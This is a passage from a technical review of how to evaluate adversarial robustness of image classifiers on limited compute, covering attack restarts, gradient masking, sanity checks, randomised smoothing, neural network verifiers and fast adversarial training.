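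Part of that drop may be chance, since a sample of 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three points and Hendrycks and colleagues do not report the result of a single run on the same images. But some of it is real. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, ran AutoAttack on what appears to be the same model, using the full test set, and measured 54.92%. AutoAttack also used compute more efficiently, taking 43 million forward and 11 million backward passes for 10,000 images, while the restarts took at least 53 million of each for 1,000.

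Restarts can level off misleadingly because some images have very few good starting points. If a single restart breaks an image with probability p, then r restarts break it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^r$$

Suppose 50 images in a test set each have p = 0.001. On average, 10 restarts break 0.5 images and 20 restarts break one, so a researcher who doubles from 10 to 20 will probably see no change and conclude that the attack has converged. A thousand restarts would break about 32 of the 50. Doubling the restarts can only expose images whose p is not much smaller than 1/r. Carlini and colleagues note that 10 random starting points have proved effective in earlier work, so 10 is a sensible minimum, but using 10 does not show that an attack has converged.

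An earlier study, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), shows a far larger effect. It tested two related methods that Kannan and colleagues had proposed alongside adversarial logit pairing. Clean logit pairing pushes together the logits of randomly paired clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither needs attacked images during training, so both take less compute. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own models because Kannan and colleagues had not released any that used these methods.

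They attacked 1,000 MNIST digits with ε at 76.5/255, first searching over step sizes and numbers of steps. The default PGD settings, 40 steps of 2.55 brightness levels, worked poorly. An attack with 200 steps of 50 levels worked much better, and they then repeated it from 10,000 starting points. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Clean | Default settings | Searched settings | Searched settings, 10,000 restarts |
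|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial training | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

For logit squeezing, the better settings removed 32 points and the restarts removed another 34. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss that each of the 10,000 restarts reached on individual images. For some images, only a small fraction of the starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee an error.

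The adversarially trained model lost only seven points because it had far fewer breakable images for the default attack to miss. The default attack was about as thorough on this model as on the logit squeezing model, finding 34% of the images that the strongest attack broke, compared with 30%. A weak attack can therefore give a roughly correct figure for a robust model but a very wrong one for a fragile model, and researchers do not know in advance which kind they are testing.

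The full attack needs at most 2×10^9 passes, which would take 4.6 days at 5,000 passes a second, though the MNIST network is small enough to run faster than that. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 16/255, 100 restarts were enough to reduce the logit squeezing model's accuracy under attack to 1.7%, compared with 27.0% under the default attack settings.

### Cycle detection

Some long runs are pointless, and the program can detect them. Fixed-step PGD often gets stuck when the loss is highest just outside the permitted region. A step along the edge overshoots the best point, the next gradient points back, and the attack alternates between two positions. If the step size is ε/4 and the attack starts from the unaltered image, each pixel change can take only nine values between −ε and ε, so the attack can return to exactly the same image.

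The procedure that Doldo and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. Start from the unaltered image with an empty record of visited points.
2. Compute the gradient, take one PGD step and clip the change to the permitted region.
3. If the model now misclassifies the image, stop and count a success.
4. If the new change is already in the record, stop and count a failure.
5. Otherwise add the change to the record and go back to 2, up to a limit of 1,000 steps.

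The record stores a short numerical fingerprint of each change instead of all its pixel values. On a deterministic model, stopping PGD at the fourth step misses no successful attack, because PGD would only repeat a loop of changes that have already failed. This shortcut doesn't work for APGD, because its next step depends on momentum and a changing step size as well as on the current point.

Doldo and colleagues tried this on 12 defended models. The best case was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it removed 96.4% of the steps. It removed about 90% on four of the five ImageNet models and 42% on the fifth. The worst case was a CIFAR-100 model on which PGD hardly ever returned to an earlier point within 1,000 steps, and it removed only 1.7%. On that model and one other, the record-keeping took slightly more time than it saved.

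A PGD run that enters a cycle will never find an adversarial example, but one may still exist. PGD left a robust accuracy of 48.19% on one of the 12 models, a large CIFAR-100 classifier (WideResNet-70-16). The surviving images used 37 steps on average, so fewer than 4% of them can have run to the limit of 1,000, and the rest must have ended in a cycle. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked what appears to be the same model with a targeted version of APGD and measured 42.70%, which is 549 fewer surviving images. Those 549 images had adversarial examples within the bound, and more than 370 of them must have ended in a cycle under PGD, even if the 549 include every image that ran to the limit.

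Using the saved steps for restarts did little to close this gap. Doldo and colleagues tested a version of the attack that jumps to a new random point whenever it detects a cycle. On the same model, this version took nearly 14 times as many steps on the surviving images and lowered robust accuracy by 0.34 points. The targeted attack, which uses a different loss, lowered it by 5.5 points.

Doldo and colleagues also claim that plain PGD is often stronger than APGD, but their evidence is doubtful. On four of seven CIFAR models, their APGD runs left robust accuracy 7 to 11 points higher than PGD did. For one of the four, an image transformer called XCiT-L12, they report 70.09% after five restarts. *Less Is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, reports 59.7% for apparently the same model, using APGD with the same loss on 1,000 test images, and sampling error can't explain a ten-point difference.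 For another of the four, known on RobustBench as Carmon2019, Doldo and colleagues report 69.35%, while Liu and colleagues measured 59.53% with the full AutoAttack, which starts with APGD. The most likely explanation is an error in how Doldo and colleagues set up APGD. Their finding that cycle detection saves computation does not depend on those runs.

### Where to spend a small compute budget

The gap between 48% and 43% on the CIFAR-100 model came from the loss. Targeted APGD is strong but slow because it tries several wrong classes one after another. Al-Najjar and Jelasity looked for a single untargeted run that would do nearly as well. Their version of APGD starts with cross-entropy loss, takes a few extra steps to stabilise the search, and then switches to the DLR loss. APGD with cross-entropy alone left accuracy at 48.12%, while the hybrid left it at 42.88% in the same 18 minutes. The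 targeted attack needed 106 minutes to reach 42.70%.

These times are for an H100, a data-centre card, but the ratio should be similar on a home computer. The gain was smaller on a CIFAR-10 classifier, from 70.28% to 67.44%. The targeted attack reached 67.29% on the same classifier. All the models were WideResNets, a common family of image classifiers, so the result may not hold for other architectures.

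Another way to save computing time is to run only some of AutoAttack's attacks. Melis and colleagues ran the attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a single RTX A6000 workstation card. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, calculated from their reported success rates, and running time in seconds.

| Classifier | APGD, cross-entropy | With targeted APGD added | All four attacks |
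|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 71.4 (74 s) | 67.8 (556 s) | 67.8 (2,449 s) |
| ResNet-18 | 61.2 (20 s) | 58.6 (139 s) | 58.6 (548 s) |
| XCiT-L12 | 59.7 (213 s) | 58.2 (1,392 s) | 58.1 (6,046 s) |
| Sparse ResNet-18 with masked gradients | 35.7 (22 s) | 24.4 (193 s) | 13.5 (672 s) |

On the three adversarially trained models, the last two attacks (FAB and Square) took about three quarters of the running time and broke at most one further image. On the fourth model, whose defence relies on gradient masking, Square lowered robust accuracy by another 11 points. Square does not use gradients, so masking does not hinder it. A researcher who drops Square to save time loses the most important attack for testing defences that mask gradients. A reasonable compromise is to run both APGD attacks on every image and Square on a sample of the images that survive them.

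In the same timings, the ResNet-18 ran about 4,600 forward-backward passes a second, close to the 5,000 assumed in the worked examples. The WideResNet ran about 1,300 and the transformer about 460.

Adaptive Auto Attack, by Liu and colleagues, saves computation by choosing which images to keep attacking. Before each restart, it sorts the surviving images by the gap between the best wrong logit and the correct one, which measures how close the model is to an error. It then drops a growing share of the images that look hardest to attack, starting with none and ending at 97%, and spends more steps on the rest. The dropped images count as robust, so the result remains a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. The method also records which kinds of starting point led to successes and uses similar ones more often later.

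In tests on nearly 50 defended models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack gave a slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every model. On average, it used about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and a fifth of its backward passes. The savings were much smaller on four defences for which ordinary PGD gave very misleading results, where the attack needed more than a third of AutoAttack's forward passes on each.

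Spiking-PGD, the method of Hou and colleagues, reduces the computation in each step by reusing layer outputs. A stored output has no computational link to the current image, so the software would return a gradient of zero. Hou and colleagues therefore pass the gradient back through the layer as if they had just computed its output. Without this change, the attack was much weaker when limited to little computation.

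On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes), Spiking-PGD beat PGD and two related attacks at every level of computation, with the largest lead at the lowest level. It also beat PGD on two networks that classify scientific papers by their citations. But the image attack ran for only 20 steps at full computation, and Hou and colleagues counted operations instead of measuring running time. Their results support using Spiking-PGD for quick trials or adversarial training, but don't show that it can replace a long final evaluation or how much time it saves on a graphics card.

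Such results are hard to compare because each paper chooses its own models, settings and compute budget. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 100 attack implementations the same maximum number of forward and backward passes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It scored each by how close it came to the best results from all the attacks combined. Only a few implementations clearly beat the rest. The comparison includes several software libraries' versions of the same attack, so researchers can use it to choose a library. However, the best known result may not be the true worst case, and an attack with a perfect score could miss whatever all the others missed.

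### How gradients mislead an attack

None of these savings help if the gradient is useless, and a useless gradient can come from something trivial. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a classifier's logits by 1,000. Every prediction stays the same, so the model is exactly as fragile as before. The cross-entropy loss L, however, has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y]$$

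where z_i is the scaled logit for class i, p_i the probability that the model assigns to that class, and y the correct class. If the correct logit used to lead by 0.2, it now leads by 200, and every wrong class gets a probability of about 10^-87 or less. A 32-bit number cannot hold a value that small, so the computer stores zero. The correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, the whole gradient is zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

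This attack would pass the doubling test perfectly, since a million steps achieve as little as one. The DLR loss avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by 1,000, so the factor cancels.

Other defences mask gradients in less obvious ways. A step that rounds pixel values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. If a masking step leaves the image nearly unchanged, as a denoising filter does, Carlini and colleagues suggest running it in the forward pass and treating it as the identity function in the backward pass. Defences that add fresh noise on each run make each gradient unreliable, but averaging over many draws can correct this. The logit pairing methods produced a bumpy loss surface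 with many local peaks, and more restarts did help attacks on them. Stopping too early and gradient masking are therefore not always separate problems, though overcoming masking with restarts takes a lot of compute.

Liu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with a regularisation-based defence whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 77.68% on CIFAR-10. PGD with four starts of 25 steps each gave 52.77%. Changing only how the starting points were chosen lowered this by 33 points, to 19.73%, with almost the same compute budget. The variant found its starting points by first moving the image to change the model's output in a random direction. AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 1.35%, and Adaptive Auto Attack reduced it to 0.89%.

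On some defended models, the successful attacks tended to begin from starting points that raised the score of the correct class, although an attacker wants to lower it. Liu and colleagues suggest gradient masking as a possible reason.

### Cheap tests for a misdirected attack

One of the quickest tests of an attack is to raise the perturbation bound, ε. A larger bound includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the success rate should never fall as ε grows. At half the brightness range, the attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If a defended model still scores 40% at that bound, the attack is not working properly. Testing eight values of ε on 100 images, with 100 steps per image, takes 80,000 passes, or 16 seconds at 5,000 passes a second.

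Random noise can also test whether a gradient attack is too weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about 100 images. If any of them makes the model misclassify an image on which the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs to be improved. With 200,000 changes per image, the test takes 2×10^7 forward passes, or about an hour. A negative result means little, because random changes rarely produce an adversarial example even on a fragile model.

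Attacks that don't use gradients are a stronger check. A white-box attack has more information, so it should break nearly every image that a gradient-free attack can break. The comparison has to be made image by image, because two attacks can have the same success rate but break different images. Square needs a few thousand forward passes per image, so 100 images take a couple of minutes at the assumed speed. It is less useful against randomised defences, which also disrupt most gradient-free attacks.

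The results of Mosbach and colleagues show how far to trust this check. They also ran SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs, on their MNIST models. SPSA reduced the logit squeezing model's accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% under default PGD, so the warning was correct. But SPSA also beat default PGD on the adversarially trained model, where accuracy was 92.9% under SPSA and 95.2% under PGD. The warning therefore shows that the gradient attack is weak, but not whether masking is the cause. After the settings search, PGD reduced the logit squeezing model's accuracy to 39.0%, well below the SPSA figure. The model would then have passed the check, although restarts later reduced its accuracy to 5.0%.

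Researchers can test attack code on a control model. Many defences change several things at once, such as the network's layers, the pre-processing and the training loss. Carlini and colleagues advise removing the parts that are supposed to provide robustness, keeping everything else, and attacking what remains. The attack should succeed on almost every image. If it doesn't, one of the remaining parts is interfering with it. For a randomised defence, the equivalent is to fix the noise to a single draw, confirm that the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness.

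Testing an attack on an undefended control model can reveal bugs, but not whether the attack's settings are strong enough for the defended model. Default PGD reduced the accuracy of Mosbach and colleagues' undefended MNIST model to 0.0%, as expected, but overestimated the robust accuracy of their logit squeezing model by more than 65 percentage points.

Planting an adversarial example in the defended model gives a harder control. Carlini and colleagues had already advised testing new attacks on deliberately broken models, and in 2022 Roland Zimmermann and colleagues turned the idea into a standard test. The researcher keeps the defended network except for its final layer. For each test image, they choose an altered version at the edge of the permitted region and train a new final layer to put that version in one class and the original and its close neighbours in the other. Each new model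 therefore has at least one adversarial example, and an adequate attack should find one for nearly every image. The researcher should also try random noise on the new model, because the test is too easy if random sampling is enough to find an adversarial example.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences. The original evaluations of 11 of them failed the test, while stronger attacks that broke these defences passed it. Training one small layer per image takes little compute because the rest of the network stays fixed. But an attack can pass the test and still fail on the real model, because replacing the final layer also removes any masking that the layer caused, for example through very large logits.

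### What a passed set of tests leaves open

These tests can show only that an attack is inadequate. Carlini and colleagues say that some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy every item on their own checklist. Pan and colleagues broke ten images that AutoAttack missed with all 100 random seeds, which shows that even a well-tested attack can miss the same images every time.

How much this matters depends on the share of breakable images that the attack finds. If A is the clean accuracy, M the accuracy measured under attack and q that share, then

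$$\text{true robust accuracy}=A-\frac{A-M}{q}$$

For a model with 90% clean accuracy and 60% accuracy under attack, the true robust accuracy depends on q, the fraction of breakable images that the attack finds. If q is 95%, the true figure is 58.4%, so the measured figure is less than two points too high. If q is 50%, the true figure is 30%. The planted test estimates q using examples planted in a modified model. Real adversarial examples may be harder to find, in which case the estimate is too high.

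Past evaluations give some idea of how much later attacks lower such figures. Liu and colleagues compared the results of a new attack with the published robust accuracies of 35 CIFAR-10 models. For 17 of them, the published figure was within 0.05 points of AutoAttack's, and the new attack lowered it by at most 0.15 points. For five others, the published figure was well above AutoAttack's, and the new attack lowered it by 23 to 77 points.

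For an adversarially trained image classifier, a failed AutoAttack run is fairly good evidence that the measured robust accuracy is close to the truth, and one graphics card can usually complete the run in a day. But AutoAttack's track record comes mostly from adversarially trained models and doesn't carry over to new kinds of defence. "Ensemble everything everywhere" kept 61.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 10.9% under attacks written for that defence. A researcher who proposes a new mechanism has to spend most of the evaluation effort on an adaptive attack against it, even if the standard attacks have converged and every test has passed.

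## Certified robustness on a small compute budget

Unlike an attack, a certification that stops too early makes a model look less robust than it is, because every image without a finished proof counts as uncertified. Less compute therefore gives a smaller guarantee or none, but not a false one, as long as the method's assumptions hold and its code is correct. A researcher with one graphics card can publish a valid certificate from a short run.

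### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with a classifier f of any size or design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses f to build a second classifier, g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 is half the brightness range.

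Suppose f answers "dog" on a share p of the noisy copies. Changing the image by δ moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. If δ is small compared with the noise, the new copies largely overlap with the old ones, so the share of "dog" answers can't fall far. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case among all classifiers with the same p. It has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the share of "dog" answers falls to

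$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. "Dog" keeps its majority while this share is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This is the two-class bound, which treats all the wrong answers as one class. A bound that uses the runner-up's actual share is always at least as large, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that it can certify an image even when p is below one half. For example, if the true shares were 45% and 20%, the radius at σ = 0.5 would be 0.18. The two-class bound is simpler because it requires estimating only one probability.

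Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Classify n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on p, with an error probability α of 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the formula for R. Otherwise abstain.

With few samples, the confidence limit is low. If 60 of 100 copies get the same class, the limit is about 0.45, so the program abstains. If 600 of 1,000 copies get the same class, the limit is about 0.55 and the radius is 0.06. In both cases, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1%.

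That chance of error applies to each image, so a run on 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. It holds only for one run per image, and it rises each time a researcher repeats the run with new noise and keeps the largest radius.

### The value of more samples

Even when all n copies get the same class, p may be slightly below 1. The lower limit is then α^(1/n), because a class with that true share would win all n votes with probability α. The largest radius that n samples can certify is

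$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

For 100 samples, 0.001^(1/100) is 0.933 and Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.50, so at σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 0.75. The table compares this ceiling with the radius for an image on which 90% of the copies agree. The times are for the full CIFAR-10 test set, scaled from the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues report for 100,000 samples on an RTX 2080 Ti, an older consumer card. They exclude the time spent on the 100 copies used to pick the class.

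| Samples per image | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 | 25 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 | 4.2 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 | 42 hours |

Taking a thousand times as many samples multiplies the certified radius by about 2.5 in the best case. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 3.81σ for 100,000 samples and requires about 218,000 for 4σ, although they say that roughly 100,000 are enough for 4σ.

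When 90% of the copies agree, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.64 however many samples are used, and 1,000 samples already reach 87% of that. Large samples therefore matter mainly for images where nearly all the copies agree. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) reports that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly shrinks the radius by about 20%.

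The saving matters more on ImageNet, where certifying each image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds. At that rate, the 500 images Cohen and colleagues certified took about 15 hours, and all 50,000 validation images would take 64 days. With 1,000 samples per image, the full validation set would take about 15 hours.

Fixing the target radius in advance also saves samples. The method in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) starts with a small batch and stops if the radius is already certified or clearly out of reach. Otherwise it draws a much larger fresh batch. The batches have to share the 0.001 error probability because each one adds a chance of a false certificate.

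### Exact and bound-based verifiers

A neural network verifier uses the network's weights to prove robustness without statistical error. A bound-based verifier passes a range of values through the network instead of a single image and computes the lowest possible lead of the correct logit over each rival. If all these leads are positive, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

Such bounds can be too loose. Suppose the lead is

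$$1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

where ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so a simple bound gives a lead of at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and proves nothing. Both terms can't be 1 at once, though. If the verifier splits the range at x = 0, one term vanishes in each half and the lead is at least 0.5, which completes the proof.

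Repeated splitting, called branch and bound, can make a verifier exact, so that with enough time it either proves the claim or finds a counterexample. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete for the most common networks. Exact verifiers therefore run under a time limit and return one of three results: verified, falsified or timed out. A bound-based verifier that doesn't split returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) proposes starting with a verifier that needs little compute and using more demanding ones only for the images it can't certify, which suits a single machine.

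*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools in the yearly competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with branch and bound. It ran on a machine with one 24 GB graphics card and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows some of its results, and the last two time limits are averages.

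| Problem set | Network weights | Time limit (seconds) | Verified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small image transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Networks trained for certification | not listed | 360 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
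| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1,200 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had been shown to work beyond about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, which makes a proof much easier, so that result is a smaller advance than the network's size suggests. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights as VGG-16 but were much harder to verify, even at ε = 1/255. The number of weights is a poor guide to whether a proof will finish. The shares of problems solved also aren't certified accuracies, because the organisers of several sets removed easy images.

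Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding agent, so building a competitive verifier no longer requires a large team. However, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN both use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, for some problems.

### How to count time-outs

When a verifier times out on an image, it has neither proved the image robust nor found a counterexample, so certified accuracy should count the image as a failure and keep it in the total. Adding the timed-out images to the verified ones gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, provided the verifier falsified all the rest.

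One problem set in the competition came from six convolutional networks trained to make verification easier. Before the competition, the set's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The last column of the table is the certified accuracy plus the time-outs. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Upper limit |
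|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one but a higher upper limit on its robust accuracy, so these runs cannot establish which is more robust. Excluding the time-outs would raise the wide network's certified accuracy from 60.28% to 70.4% without proving any more inputs robust.

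Some published work excludes time-outs from its robustness statistics. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which verifies simplified parts of networks, does this with a limit of 45 seconds per query. It reports how many queries timed out, from 1% to 5% in the main experiments, so readers can correct for them. If 5% were excluded, a reported robustness rate of 80% would mean a rate between 76% and 81% over all queries.

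Time-outs also use most of the computing time. The wide network's 1,433 time-outs at 2/255 alone would take nearly 17 days if run one after another on one machine. A shorter time limit would shorten the run but lower the certified accuracy, so the limit and the hardware belong next to the result. Running PGD first saves some of this time, because the verifier can skip every image on which the attack succeeds.

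### What a certificate covers

Each certificate applies to one image. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often the method would succeed on similar images. Cohen and colleagues' 49% certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images has a margin of sampling error of about 4.4 percentage points.

A certificate also covers only one type of change. Smoothing with Gaussian noise limits the overall size ‖δ‖₂, whereas most of the attacks described so far limit the change to each pixel. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the overall size of the change is

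$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$$

At σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples just covers this, but one of 10,000 does not. ImageNet images at the usual resolution have about 150,000 values, so the radius of 0.5 used for the 49% figure covers a change of only a third of a brightness level in every pixel, while RobustBench allows four levels. Neither kind of certificate covers a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign.

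Smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier g, not the original classifier f, so a downloaded classifier certified this way has no guarantee when used without the noise. It may also make a poor g, because ordinary training doesn't include images with so much noise. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images for this reason.

When g classified ImageNet images using 100 noisy copies per prediction, each image took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%. An attacker can make it abstain more often by finding a change within the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie.

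### Rounding and coding errors

Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound what these networks actually output. An attacker who supplies the network could exploit this, but such networks are built to deceive, so they are weak evidence of how often verification fails for ordinary ones.

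Errors can also occur without a malicious network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to a pretrained network that contradicted an exact verifier's robustness claims. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports an adversarial example inside the certified radius of an unaltered test image. It recommends interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number so that the true value always lies between them.

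A coding error can make a certifier's result wrong by much more than a rounding error would. Some certifiers compute a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a published certifier that computed a bound of zero for a network with tiny weights. A bound of zero means that no change to the input can affect the output, but the slightest change around an input of 0 flips this network's prediction.

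Smoothing depends on its noise as well. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) considers attacks through the random-number generator that produces it.

In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. A wrong answer lost 150 points, a correct one earned 10 and a time-out scored zero. But the judges could detect a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer problems as verified, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The organisers of that problem set had removed images that PGD could attack successfully, and they warned that the set might not expose faulty verifiers. ACT's higher score could therefore reflect either a better method or a bug.

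A researcher can run a similar check on a single machine by attacking the certified images. One adversarial example inside the bound proves that a deterministic certificate is false.

### Certified and attack-tested accuracy

At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%. The best attack-tested accuracy on RobustBench in 2024 was 73.71%, about twice as high. The two figures come from different models, so the gap between them does not measure the uncertainty about either model's robust accuracy.

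The certified network's true robust accuracy on the test set is known to within 1.34 points, so a better verifier could raise its score by at most that much. The score is low because training for certification greatly reduces accuracy. The network classifies only 57.19% of clean images correctly, which is less than the RobustBench model's accuracy under attack. That model is probably more robust, but this is inferred from a failed attack rather than proved. The leading RobustBench networks are also far larger than the CIFAR classifiers in the competition.

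The comparison is harder on ImageNet, where certificates usually cover changes limited only in overall size. Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy falls from 49% at a radius of 0.5 to 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, which can certify an image in a single forward pass without adding noise. Their certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is 8 points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks, but the largest have over a billion weights. A single machine could check such a certificate quickly, but training the network on one would be difficult.

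## Training experiments on small models

A training experiment compares ways of training a model, so the researcher has to train every model in the comparison, whereas attacks and certificates start from a finished model. On one graphics card, this usually means small networks and short runs. The results may then depend on how carefully the researcher tuned each method, and they may not hold for larger networks.

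### The cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low on the worst permitted version of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the training program approximates it with a few steps of PGD on each batch and then updates the weights using the altered images. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. PGD with k steps adds k more of each, so training takes about k + 1 times as long.

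Counting operations gives a somewhat lower figure. A backward pass takes about as much work as a forward pass if it computes gradients only for the image, and about twice as much in ordinary training, where it computes them for the weights. An ordinary update therefore takes as much work as three forward passes, and each PGD step as much as two. Ten steps and an update add up to 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted 27, or nine times. They trained with TRADES, a popular variant that also compares the model's outputs on the clean and altered versions of each image.

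### Robust training in six minutes

The simplest way to save compute is to use a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) starts from the unaltered image and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Training with FGSM takes only about twice as long as ordinary training, but the method had a poor reputation because the resulting models resisted FGSM and failed against PGD.

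In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which computes the gradients for the images and the weights in the same backward pass. The method trains on each batch several times in a row, updating both the weights and the perturbation to the images each time. It cuts the number of passes through the dataset by the same factor, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training.

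In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) noticed that free adversarial training is nearly FGSM training, except that each attack continues from the previous change to the images instead of starting from zero. They suspected that it worked because of the non-zero start. Their version starts from a random point in the permitted region, takes one step of 1.25ε and clips the result.

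They also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. One raises the learning rate steadily from zero to a maximum, then lowers it, which reduces the number of epochs needed. The other does much of the arithmetic in 16 bits. The table shows how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255, on a single RTX 2080 Ti.

| Training method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
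|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with 7 steps, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| "Free", original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD with 7 steps, DAWNBench techniques | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| "Free", DAWNBench techniques | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
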